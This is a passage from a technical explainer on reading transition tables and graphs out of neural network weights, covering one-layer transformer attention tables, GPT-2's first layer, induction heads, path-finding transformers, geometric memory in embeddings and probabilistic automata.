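| means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "honest yes means", head 1 gives 98.7% of its attention to "yes" and adds 3.95 to the lead of "true" over "false". Head 2 gives 99.3% of its attention to "honest", which has no effect on the lead, so it subtracts only 0.03. If these two words are the only candidates, "true" has a probability of 0.98. After "liar yes means", the heads swap roles, and "false" has a probability of 0.98.

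Reading skip-trigrams off these tables would give "yes … means true" from head 1 and "yes … means false" from head 2, which seem to cancel out. "Honest" and "liar" would not appear in the list, although they determine which head has any effect.

Much of the original claim still holds. The expansion is exact, so the tables are enough to calculate every prediction the model makes. One can also record the attention weights on a particular text and hold them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues suggest. The logits are then a weighted sum of table rows, which shows exactly how much each earlier token contributed. Within a row of the query-key table, the difference between two scores always determines the ratio of the two attention weights, so "look" gets four times as much attention as one "keep", whatever else is in the context.

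One cannot know the effect of a single pair of cells just by looking at it, because the effect depends on which other tokens tend to occur in the same text. The weights do not directly contain this information.

### The first attention layer of GPT-2

In a deeper transformer, only the first attention layer receives the embeddings before any other layer has added to them, so its query-key tables are almost as easy to compute as those of a one-layer model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) computed these tables for the smallest version of GPT-2 without running it on any text. This 2019 language model has 12 heads per layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

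GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding and a constant vector, called a bias, to each query. Multiplying out the attention score gives six terms. In this list, the current position's part comes first and the attended position's part second:

```
token × token        position × position      bias × token
token × position     position × token         bias × position
```

Layer normalisation divides each term by a number that depends on the tokens and positions involved. (There is a bias on the keys too, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row, so softmax cancels it.)

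The token × token term corresponds to the query-key table. In head 7, the row for "iens" has its highest values at "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The row for "Jackson" is highest at "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Each of these rows ranks likely predecessors of the current token, so the table resembles a transition table read backwards. Kamoda and colleagues connect this with detokenization, the hypothesis that early layers reassemble words and names that the tokenizer split.

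Kamoda and colleagues also measured, for every current token, how well a head's scores pick out the tokens that often precede it in a large collection of web text. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Heads 7, 11 and 6 averaged 0.88, 0.81 and 0.79, while four of the twelve heads were below 0.5. One of those four was head 1, which mainly attends to earlier copies of the current token. Frequent pairs count for more, so a head that favoured common tokens would probably do well too. The examples are better evidence that the table contains specific pairs, though the researchers chose the words themselves.

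Two of the other terms, position × position and bias × position, favour nearby tokens regardless of what they are. On real text, head 7's attention followed this prediction closely, but head 1's did not. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to head 1's very large token × token scores.

Layer normalisation also affects the scores. The vector for the first position has an unusually high variance, so the division in layer normalisation shrinks what would otherwise be a strongly negative score. The first token of a text can therefore get an exceptionally high score, which an analysis that left out normalisation would not predict.

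This analysis describes where the layer attends. The layer's output passes through eleven more layers before reaching the logits, so an output table for this layer would cover only its direct path to the logits. The six-term split also depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors and biases, which many newer models don't have.

### Transitions that are in no table

With a second attention layer, a model can estimate transition probabilities from the prompt itself. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the first three As are followed by B, C and B, so counting bigrams in the prompt alone gives an estimate of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C after an A.

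A one-layer model is badly suited to finding the B that followed an earlier A. A head would have to give B's position a high score because of the token before it, but in the first layer the key at a position depends only on that position and the token there.

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied the simpler task of repeating whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. They proved that for a one-layer model to do this, the product of the number of heads, the number of dimensions and the bits of precision has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. Their proof uses a sequence with k arbitrary bits, in which the current token occurs once before, directly in front of the bit to be repeated. Each head's sum over the bits doesn't depend on where that earlier occurrence is, so the heads' sums must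 contain enough information to recover any of the k bits. With two layers, the number of heads and dimensions can stay fixed, and the precision has to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

The two-layer solution uses what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head. A head in layer 1 copies the identity of each token into the next position. The induction head, in layer 2, attends to the positions where this copy matches the current token, and copies the tokens at those positions. In A B A C A B A, the matching positions contain B, C and B. Equal attention to all three gives 2/3 B and 1/3 C, the estimate above. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each, plus MLPs and layer normalisation, are also enough when the next token depends on any fixed number of previous tokens.

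Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although statistics from the training text could not have helped. Heads in trained language models seldom attend this precisely. In one such model, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines, even the head most focused on the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention. The weights of an induction head contain a rule for matching and copying, but not the probability of B after A, which exists only while the model is processing that prompt.

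In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) combined stored transitions with transitions from the prompt. They generated character sequences using bigram probabilities from Shakespeare, except that within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor. They picked these successors anew for every sequence. Once a trigger had appeared with its successor, a two-layer transformer predicted the successor correctly more than 99% of the time if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer transformer was correct about 55% of the time.

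Bietti and colleagues then trained a simplified two-layer model in which one matrix, W_F, could store the Shakespeare bigrams. The product W_E W_F W_U gives a transition table at any point in training. This table came close to the true probabilities early on, while the induction head took longer to form. Later in training the table became slightly less accurate, perhaps because W_F had also begun to use the induction head's output.

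Even an accurate table would not have predicted what the model did after a repeated character. The model usually followed the induction head if the head retrieved a successor that was unlikely in Shakespeare, but tended to rely on the stored bigrams if the successor was among the most likely ones.

The prompt can also determine which of several stored tables a model uses. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. When there were fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised their transition tables. It averaged information about adjacent pairs over the whole prompt, and this average identified the chain. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from one chain's sequence while the model was processing a sequence from another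 chain, the model made predictions using the first chain's transition table.

With more than 94 chains, the model formed an induction head instead and could handle chains it had never seen. This did not always last, and Gibson and colleagues estimate that, with up to about 7,000 chains, the model will memorise the tables if trained for long enough.

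## A transformer trained to find paths: recovering a graph's edges

A recovered transition graph is easiest to check in an artificial task. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on paths through known graphs and tried to read the edges from the weights. These transformers have MLPs, so their logits don't split exactly into tables the way an attention-only model's do, and the extraction is approximate.

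### The task

Each node of the graph is one token. A training sequence names a source and a target and then gives a valid path between them. For a path from A to D through B, the sequence is:

```
A D A B D (end of line)
```

At test time the model gets only "A D", not the graph, and has to write the path. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) build each graph by putting the nodes in a fixed order and adding an edge from each node to each later node with probability 0.1, which gives about 500 edges for 100 nodes. They then sample 20 paths for each source and target chosen for training. They always include pairs joined directly by an edge in the training set, so every edge occurs in the data at least once.

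Two matrices of zeros and ones contain everything needed to find a path. The adjacency matrix has a 1 in row i, column k if there is an edge from i to k. The reachability matrix has a 1 in row t, column k if some path leads from k to t, and every node counts as reaching itself. The procedure compares the current node's row of the adjacency matrix with the target's row of the reachability matrix, moves to any node that has a 1 in both, and repeats until it reaches the target.

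Take a graph with four edges: A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E. The path starts at A and the target is D.

| Next node | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency, row A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reachability, row D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only B scores 2. Multiplying the sums by 5 and using them as logits gives B a probability of 0.98.

Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer, one head and roughly as many dimensions as nodes can do this. Attention retrieves the target's row of the reachability matrix, and the MLP supplies the current node's row of the adjacency matrix. But they chose those weights by hand, and training might produce different ones.

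### Two rows added together

To work out what training does, Wang and colleagues simplified the model. Attention goes entirely to the second token, which is the target. The MLP is a single matrix M with no nonlinear function, the value matrix is T, and each dimension stands for one node. (They call the two matrices W^M and W^V.) What remains is a sum of two table cells:

```
logit of next node k = M[current node, k] + T[target, k]
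```

The gradient for a cell of M has the same form as in the model with no layers, except that it adds up the errors over all targets. It is the number of times the model expects k to follow i in the training data, minus the number of times k really does. Their Theorem 3 distinguishes three cases:

- If i occurs as a current node but k never follows it, the actual count is zero and the expected count is always positive, so training keeps lowering the cell.
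- If k does follow i somewhere, the cell can't fall forever. Once it is low enough, the expected count drops below the actual one and training raises the cell again.
- If i never occurs as a current node, the gradient is zero and the cell keeps its starting value.

Training therefore tends to leave observed edges with higher values in M than other pairs. The same argument applies to T, where the higher values are for nodes that come next on some training path to the target. This is observed reachability, which omits much of true reachability. A node that appears in paths to D only as the starting point doesn't count as observed for D, because the model never has to predict it as a next step.

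Wang and colleagues checked this on one graph with ten nodes and three training sets: all the one-edge paths, those plus 20% of the longer paths, and all paths. M matched the adjacency matrix each time. T changed with the training set and always marked only the reachability shown in the training paths.

The theorem gives directions of movement and no final values. Two non-edges can end up far apart, because the pressure on M[i, k] fades once T has made k improbable. The split between the tables isn't unique either. Adding 3 to column k of M and subtracting 3 from column k of T changes no logit at all, and each row of M has the usual arbitrary constant. Comparing two raw cells of M can therefore mislead, whether they share a row or a column. A contrast of four cells is safe, since both kinds of constant cancel:

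```
M[i, k] − M[i, l] − M[j, k] + M[j, l]
```

### The recipe for a full one-layer model

A real one-layer transformer has no matrix M. The edge information is spread over W_E, the MLP and W_U. Wang and colleagues build a substitute for M one row at a time:

```
for each node i:
    x     = row i of W_E
    row i = MLP(x) × W_U  +  x × W_U
stack the rows: one row per current node, one column per next node
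```

The second term is the direct path. The substitute for T uses the same two terms but first multiplies x by the value matrix. Neither calculation requires running the model on any paths from the graph.

The reason for these particular terms lies in what the layer computes when all attention is on the target. Let x be the current node's embedding and v the target's embedding after the value matrix. The logits are then:

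```
( MLP(x + v) + x + v ) × W_U
```

The terms x and v are separate, but MLP(x + v) mixes the two nodes, so the recipe replaces it with MLP(x) + MLP(v). Wang and colleagues tested this replacement by comparing the logits from the two versions over all pairs of nodes. The average cosine similarity was 0.926 for graphs with 100 nodes and between 0.870 and 0.924 for larger ones, which they call a good approximation.

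That seems generous to me as a description of angles between about 22 and 30 degrees.

Cosine similarity is also affected by any constant added to all the logits, even though softmax cancels it, so the figures may make the approximation look better than it is. Feng and colleagues, who reuse the method, call the resulting tables "diagnostics of the learned weights, not decompositions of the actual logits". Both groups also leave layer normalisation out of the calculation, although their trained models use it.

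### What the tables contained

Wang and colleagues used 120 dimensions throughout and graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. With 100 nodes, the edge table closely matched the adjacency matrix, with large entries for all the edges and only the edges. With more nodes than dimensions, the match was less clear. Almost all edges still had large entries, but Wang and colleagues don't say that all large entries were edges.

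The blur again comes from the rank limit, which the MLP does not remove. For graphs of 300 nodes, Feng and colleagues measured a difference between the average entries for edges and non-edges of 0.11 with 120 dimensions and 0.20 with 384. The models also became worse at finding paths as the graphs grew, and Wang and colleagues could not make up for this by using up to six layers and six heads.

Both averages include only pairs in which the second node comes later in the fixed order. This makes the comparison fairer, since all the backward pairs are non-edges that would be easy to get right. But the gap between the averages doesn't show how many edges a cutoff would miss or wrongly add, and Wang and colleagues don't report those counts.

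They also tried Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. With four blocks, the graph has 73 nodes, one for each possible arrangement, and its edges are the legal moves. With 120 dimensions, the edge table matched almost perfectly. In the reachability table, the columns for 24 nodes had noticeably lower values than the rest. These nodes are the arrangements in which all four blocks form one tower. The only legal move from a tower is to take off the top block, which undoes the move that completed it, so a path without repetitions can start or end at a tower but never pass through one.

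An edge that occurs in the training data can still be hard to find in the table. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared edge frequencies with learned weights on Blocksworld and found that some rare edges had low weights.

All of this relies on attention going to the target. In the one-layer, one-head models, nearly all attention went there when averaged over the test paths, most clearly with 100 and 200 nodes. In the larger two-head models of Feng and colleagues, however, only one head attended to the target. The other attended to the current position, so it also passed on information about the current node, which the recipe for the edge table leaves out.

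### Paths that need two training paths joined

In the four-edge example, suppose that the only training path to D is the single step from B. B is its source, so row D of T marks nothing but D itself. The model now has to get from A to D:

| Next node | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed adjacency, row A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed reachability, row D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
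| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B, C and D tie, but only B is right, because C leads away from the target and A has no edge to D. The training data contain both steps of the correct path, but no path that joins them.

Wang and colleagues sorted their test pairs by how much they require joining parts of different training paths. A pair has degree 0 if the source occurs after the start of some training path to the target. It has degree 1 if a direct successor of the source does, and degree 2 if the nearest such node is two steps away. All other pairs have degree 3. Accuracy was much lower for degrees 2 and 3 in most cases, even with six layers and six heads.

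*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one-layer models with 120 dimensions on 100-node graphs. With ordinary training, the models reached 92.6% for degree 0, 86.6% for degree 1, 63.8% for degree 2 and 30.8% for degree 3.

In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training loss. For any current node and target that occur together in the training data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies of the next nodes. Assigning probability to a step that never occurred with that pair increases the loss, even if the step is valid.

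This argument depends on the simplified model using the same cells for different combinations of current node and target. At the start of a degree-2 test path, the current node and the target have never occurred together in training, so the training loss has no term for that prediction. The 2025 paper on reinforcement learning states that if a model can treat every combination separately, any distribution is optimal for combinations absent from training. In the simplified model, raising T[D, B] would help with the trip from A to D, but it would also make B more likely in the training examples with target D, where B never came next.

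A real transformer has no separate cell for each pair, so it might generalise where the simplified model can't, but the evidence is mixed. In *ALPINE*, reachable nodes that the training paths had not shown scored almost the same as unreachable ones. Feng and colleagues compared the same three groups (observed reachable, unobserved reachable and unreachable nodes) in 15 combinations of model and graph size. The observed nodes always scored highest, but in 13 of the 15 combinations the unobserved reachable nodes scored closer to them than to the unreachable nodes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models got better at inferring indirect connections in grid-shaped graphs, but did not improve comparably on graphs made of disconnected chains.

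### Predicting two steps ahead

Zhong and colleagues changed the training objective so that the model also has to predict the node after next. They added a transfer matrix, which turns the vector that predicts the next node into one that predicts the node after it. If the first vector predicts k, the second should predict the successors of k, so the new objective rewards a transfer matrix that encodes the graph's edges.

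The two-step loss can also teach the model reachability that no training path shows. Suppose a training path runs from F through G and H to J, and another node, K, has an edge to H but never occurs on a path to J. From F, the model must predict H as the node after next. The transfer matrix links both G and K to H, so raising the score of either helps. Training therefore raises both T[J, G] and T[J, K]. The increase in T[J, K] is a correct inference, since K can reach J through H. Training also raises M[F, K], although there may be no edge from F to K.

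In the simplified model with 100 nodes, the benefit was much larger than the damage. Cells of M averaged 2.57 for true edges and 0.13 for the false edges that this process could create. Cells of T averaged 0.89 for observed reachability, 0.31 for reachability that was true but unobserved, and −1.21 for unreachable pairs.

For the full model, Zhong and colleagues read the edges from the transfer matrix by multiplying it by W_E on one side and W_U on the other. The entries of the resulting table averaged 0.82 for edges and −0.01 for non-edges. They then tried adding the embedding of the true next node to the transfer matrix's input, which they call next-token injection, and the averages became 4.01 and −0.05. Injection makes the matrix's task much like that of the model with no layers. Zhong and colleagues give no measure of spread with these averages, so we can't tell from them whether the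 values for edges and non-edges overlap.

The transfer matrix is a good record of the transition graph, but the trained model doesn't use it when predicting the nodes of a path one at a time.

With a linear transfer matrix and injection, accuracy rose to 69.5% for degree 2 and 39.3% for degree 3. More elaborate transfer layers raised these to about 73% and 45%. Having too few dimensions still reduced accuracy. On 300-node graphs with 120 dimensions, two-step training without injection lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56% to 50%. With 320 dimensions and injection, degree-2 accuracy was 65%.

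Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, call the earlier analysis largely qualitative and note that it covers only models whose predictions share one output matrix. In the task they studied, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph. Two-step training led a small two-layer model to search backward, with the first layer attending to the end node and the second finding the node with an edge leading to it. As with an induction head, the weights contain a method but no particular graph, so there would be no edge table to extract.

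### What a language model does not offer

The recipe feeds one node at a time through the MLP, so it can't detect anything that depends on two nodes jointly. For example, Feng and colleagues trained models to output a special abort token whenever the last step of a path was not an edge. Adding a score for the previous node to a score for the current one can't, in general, determine whether the step is an edge, for the same reason that fixed contributions from each word can't solve the task with "honest" and "liar".

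After an invalid step, the trained model gave the abort token an average probability of 99.99%, compared with 56.6% for the best additive model on the same data. Interventions on similar models showed that the check uses both attention to the previous node and the MLP. Blocking that attention in both heads cut the abort probability from 0.987 to 0.008, and setting the MLP's output to zero removed the response entirely. Wang and colleagues did no comparable test of the edge table in *ALPINE*, such as changing one entry and seeing whether the model's paths change accordingly.

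Language depends on joint effects of this kind all the time, and the recipe's other conditions are just as hard to meet. In the path task, the next step depends only on the current node and the target, and the target is always the second token. Sentences have no token with such a fixed role, and attention in a language model shifts with the context. The recipe also requires that the MLP receive little besides the embeddings of those two tokens, and in a model with dozens of layers, only the first MLP comes close to meeting that condition.

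The number of dimensions is also a problem. The edge table was sharp with 100 nodes and 120 dimensions, but the smallest GPT-2 has about 65 times as many tokens as dimensions. Finally, text lacks the path task's clean division between edges and non-edges, so the division has to be made by choosing a cutoff.

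## Transformers that store a graph as distances between embeddings

The reachability tables of Wang and colleagues marked almost only the connections that appeared in the training paths, but other transformers learn connections that never occur in their data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models trained on the individual edges of a graph, nodes several steps apart could have similar embeddings. This helps a model find paths but makes the edges harder to recover from the weights.

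### Two ways to store an edge

Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish associative memory from geometric memory. In their simplest forms, with Φ(u) for the embedding of node u, these are:

```
associative:   logit(u → v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)
               W = sum over all edges (a, b) of Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ

geometric:     logit(u → v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)
```

In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, nearly orthogonal vectors, and the matrix W stores the edges. If the vectors have length 1, the term in W for an edge from a to b adds 1 to the logit of b after a and almost nothing to any other logit. W is therefore the adjacency matrix in rotated coordinates, and the embeddings alone contain no information about the graph.

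A geometric memory has no W, so the embeddings of neighbours must have high dot products. This tends to raise the dot products of other pairs too. If the embeddings of A and B are 30 degrees apart, and so are those of B and C, then those of A and C are at most 60 degrees apart. With vectors of length 1, their dot product is at least 0.5, even if no edge joins A and C.

With enough dimensions, dot products can also store edges without this side effect. Each edge gets its own dimension, in which its two endpoints have a 1 and every other node has a 0. The dot product is then 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. The trained models that Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined mostly did not use an arrangement like this.

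### A cycle of six nodes

What the trained models store resembles the leading eigenvectors of the graph. An eigenvector of the adjacency matrix gives each node a number, such that adding up the numbers of a node's neighbours always yields the node's own number times a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. On a cycle of six nodes, the eigenvectors are waves, and the adjacency matrix is a sum of their contributions. Multiplied by 6, these are:

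| Wave | Eigenvalue | Same node | 1 step apart | 2 steps apart | 3 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| once around (two waves) | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| twice around (two waves) | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| alternating | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum | | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All the waves together reproduce the edges exactly. The two waves that go around once give only the layout, placing the nodes at the corners of a hexagon. With these two alone, the score between two nodes falls steadily with distance, so each node scores highest with itself and its neighbours no longer stand out sharply.

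Counting walks shows why these waves carry information about distant nodes. Suppose a walker can stay put or move to a neighbour at each step. There are 51 five-step walks from a node back to itself, 46 to each neighbour, 35 to each node two steps away and 30 to the opposite node. Allowing the walker to stay put adds 1 to every eigenvalue, and taking five steps raises the results to the fifth power, which gives 243, 32, 0 and −1. The constant wave adds the same amount to every count, so nearly all the differences come from the waves that go around once.

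A model that uses the same vectors for input and output, with nothing in between, cannot represent the waves with negative eigenvalues. Models with separate output vectors or a matrix between input and output can represent them, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues often found alternating patterns in such models, like those in Liu's walks around a circle. These patterns lower a node's logit for itself. The alternation usually disappeared when they added an edge from each node to itself in the training data.

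### Finding the right arm of a star

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which thousands of separate arms lead out from one root. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the model on every edge as a two-token sequence, in both directions. They also trained it on whole paths for 75% of the arms. The prompt is the arm's last node, called the leaf, followed by a few dummy tokens that allow extra computation, and the model must write the path from the root to that leaf. The test uses the remaining arms, whose edges the model has seen only one at a time.

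The first node after the root is the hardest to predict. The model has to choose from thousands of candidates, and to choose correctly it has to link the leaf to the start of its arm. After that, each node has only one successor.

A model with an associative memory would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on, without outputting the intermediate nodes. Learning such a chain is hard when training rewards only the final answer. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the 12-layer transformer still failed to learn the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

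With learned embeddings, Noroozizadeh and colleagues got these accuracies on the held-out arms. For "first node only", the path examples trained nothing but the choice of arm:

| Arms | Nodes per arm, without the root | Transformer, full path | Transformer, first node only | Mamba, full path | Mamba, first node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
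| 10,000 | 9 | 40% | 57% | 80% | 64% |

Guessing an arm would succeed 0.01% or 0.02% of the time, so even the 40% is far above chance. The results for Mamba show that attention is not essential.

The embeddings suggest how the models choose the correct arm. A leaf's embedding is closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, even on arms without any path training. A model could therefore choose the arm in one comparison, by picking the root's neighbour most similar to the leaf, instead of following a chain of lookups.

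The transformer needed edge examples in both directions to write the path from root to leaf. When the examples ran only outward from the root, it scored 0% on all three graphs. With only inward edges, it also scored 0% from root to leaf, although it could often write the path from leaf to root on the two smaller graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect this with the reversal curse, in which language models that have learned to predict B from A tend to fail at predicting A from B. They do not know whether the missing direction harms the embeddings or only the retrieval.

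They also tried graphs that branch at every node. Accuracy was 88% to 100% when the test leaves shared branches with training leaves, but 4% to 91% when whole branches were missing from the path training. The second setting is the fairer test of whether the models can join edges that appeared only separately in training.

### Why do the models store distances?

Leaves resembled the first nodes of their arms even in models trained only on edges, weakly in the transformer and more strongly in Mamba. This suggests that the layout does not come only from the path examples, which reward the model for linking distant nodes. When the researchers then trained an edge-only transformer on paths, its accuracy briefly reached 100%, 100% and 42% on the three graphs before collapsing.

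However, an earlier version of the paper also compares the average distance between all nodes of an arm with the distance between arms, and this comparison showed no clustering in the edge-only transformer. An alternating pattern could explain both results. In arms of five or nine nodes, the leaf is an even number of steps from the first node, so an alternating pattern would put the two on the same side. In the average over all nodes, the distances between nodes an odd number of steps apart and those an even number apart would partly cancel out. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not test this.

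Lack of space doesn't explain the layout either, because one emerged even when the researchers gave a small linear network 512 dimensions to store a cycle of 15 nodes. This happened even without weight decay or dropout, two common ways of discouraging large or intricate solutions. The same network learned all the edges associatively when the researchers froze the random embeddings and trained only the matrix between them.

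Training seems to produce associative storage sooner than it produces a layout. With frozen embeddings, associative storage took two steps of gradient descent, while layouts took 100 to 200. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no layout formed. Still, they don't support the idea that associative storage is hard to find.

The layout is not necessarily more compact than a list of neighbours. In a one-way cycle of 1,024 nodes, recording each node's successor takes 10 bits per node, while recording its position on a 512 × 512 grid takes 18. Recording both neighbours would take 20 bits, so neither method has a large advantage.

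These experiments show that the familiar pressures are unnecessary, but training settings still affect the outcome. To measure this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept only the factors in the middle matrix that stretch or flip the embeddings' main directions, and checked whether every neighbour scored higher than every non-neighbour. With small starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01, the smallest gap between a neighbour's score and a non-neighbour's was 7.87, so the embeddings contained the edges. With much larger starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.0001, the smallest gap was −0.75, and the embeddings had stayed nearly at right angles to each other. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout made the storage more geometric again.

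### A simpler model that can only use distances

To find out where the layout comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle matrix. What remains is a simple version of Node2Vec, a method that represents the nodes of a graph as vectors. It is also the model with no layers, except that the embedding and output vectors are the same. If V is the matrix of embeddings, T the true transition table and P the predicted one, each training step changes V by:

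```
change in V = η C V,     C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ
```

Here η is the learning rate. If the starting embeddings are large and nearly at right angles, each node at first predicts itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. On the six-node cycle, C then shrinks the waves at different rates: 1 for those that go around once, 3 for those that go around twice and 4 for the alternating one. As the embeddings begin to overlap, P changes, and the waves that go around once stop shrinking first. The others keep shrinking until little but the hexagon is left.

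Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preference for the leading eigenvectors a spectral bias. They observed it on several small graphs, using embeddings with far more dimensions (100) than the graphs had nodes, but they have no general proof.

For a cycle, one can check that the ring gives this model its lowest possible loss, however many dimensions the embeddings have. The loss is convex in the table of dot products, and adding any other wave to the ring either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. This is true for both six and fifteen nodes. Sharing the input and output vectors probably favors the ring by itself, because every extra direction then increases a node's dot product with itself, which assigns probability to a step that never occurs.

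This argument does not apply to deeper models, where other layers can cancel the unwanted logit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own analysis, which cannot explain why a model uses distances when associative storage is also available. They found that the simple model's layouts were tidier than those of transformers, and they conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

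### False edges in the extracted table

The best ring for six nodes gives these transition probabilities:

| Next node | Probability for each such node | Edge in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| same node | 0.39 | no |
| 1 step away | 0.22 | yes |
| 2 steps away | 0.07 | no |
| 3 steps away | 0.04 | no |

A cutoff of 0.1 returns all the true edges, plus a false one from each node to itself. A cutoff of 0.05 also connects nodes two steps apart. On an irregular graph, there may be no cutoff that separates the true edges from the false ones.

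False edges could be a worse problem for the path-star graph. If the five nodes of an arm have nearly the same embedding, a table of dot products would give all ten pairs of these nodes about the same score, although only four of the pairs are edges. Unlike interference weights, which arise when a model stores more connections than it has room for, these false edges reflect the graph's structure. They might be useful for finding which nodes belong together.

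The rest of the network can correct such errors. In the small transformers, each node's neighbours were its most probable successors, even though the similarities between embeddings extended well beyond neighbours. Multiplying W_E by W_U therefore gives a different graph from prompting the model with one node at a time. If storage were purely associative and the input and output vectors were shared, the product would contain almost nothing except edges from each node to itself, because the real edges would be stored in the weights between the two matrices.

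Embeddings can also contain several kinds of edge at once. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a person, "birthplace" and a city. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for its answers, and the MLP selected the one that matched the relation. The researchers then froze the MLP and supplied new embeddings for a new set of facts. The MLP still retrieved the right answers, so it contained a general selection rule and none of the facts. The recipe for path-finding models would not work as is on such an MLP, because it feeds in one subject at a time and leaves out the relation that determines the answer.

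### How far this conflicts with ALPINE

In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues concluded that next-token training does not teach a transformer to infer reachability by joining paths. The path-star models do something very similar on their held-out arms. But the two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Noroozizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in the theory | fixed, at right angles | learned |
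| Embeddings in the main experiments | learned, 120 dimensions | learned, 384 or 784 dimensions |
| Training sequences | source, target and path | single edges, plus a leaf and its path |
| Reversed edges | no | yes |
| Graph | 100 to 500 nodes, many routes | 20,001 to 90,001 nodes, one route to each leaf |

The theorem in *ALPINE* still holds, because nodes cannot become similar in its simplified model. But that restriction can't explain the failure in the experiments, where the embeddings could move.

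Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the edge examples explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues trained only on paths. Their own results suggest that the reversed edges in particular matter. Without those, the path-star transformer failed completely, even though it still trained on every outward edge and most of the paths. This condition is the closest to *ALPINE*, and the two papers' results agree there. But reversed edges can't be the full explanation, because transformers trained on the small graphs developed a layout from edges in one direction.

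The structure of the graph may matter as much as the data. Dot products between shared embeddings are symmetric, so they don't show which of two nodes can be reached from the other. In a chain from A to B to C, both A and C are close to B, but only C can be reached from it. This hardly matters on a path-star graph, because the model only has to decide which arm the leaf belongs to. In a graph with many routes, a node close to the target may lie beyond it or on a side branch.

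The embeddings also have to store more when a graph has more routes. In one construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, the embeddings hold the answers to every question that chains k relations, and the number of dimensions grows with R^k, where R is the number of relations. With two relations and k = 10, each node has 2^10 = 1,024 answers. A leaf in a path-star graph has only one route back to the root, so one shared direction per arm is enough.

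The results therefore conflict mainly where Wang and colleagues generalise from their experiments to next-token training in general. Neither paper reports the most direct test, which would be to add reversed edges to the training data of *ALPINE* and measure the reachability table again.

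## Recurrent networks and taxi routes: recovering hidden states from behaviour

In the path-finding models, each node of the graph was a token, so a table with one row per token had room for every edge. Other sequences depend on a state that no single token reveals. Suppose a source produces the tokens a and b, and has two states, named after whether the number of bs so far is even or odd:

```
even --a, 0.8--> even     even --b, 0.2--> odd
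odd  --a, 0.3--> odd      odd  --b, 0.7--> even
```

After "b", the source is in the odd state, so the next token is "a" with probability 0.3. After "bb", the current token is still "b", but the probability of "a" is 0.8. Since successive "b"s lead to the odd and even states in turn, a bigram table gives the average, 0.55, which is wrong in both cases. The last ten tokens don't determine the state either, because it also depends on the "b"s before them.

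This source is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a next-token distribution for each state, and a rule that gives the new state for each state and token. It is called "deterministic" because, under this rule, the tokens so far determine the state, even though the tokens themselves are random. An ordinary deterministic finite automaton has the same kind of rule but no probabilities. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a sequence that ends in one of them. If "even" is the accepting state, the automaton accepts every sequence with an even number of bs.

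The nodes of the transition graph are now hidden states, and the arrows are labelled with tokens. We can still define the states by behaviour alone. Two prefixes belong to the same state if the same continuations are valid after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, grouping prefixes this way gives the smallest possible deterministic automaton.

### Dividing up a recurrent network's state

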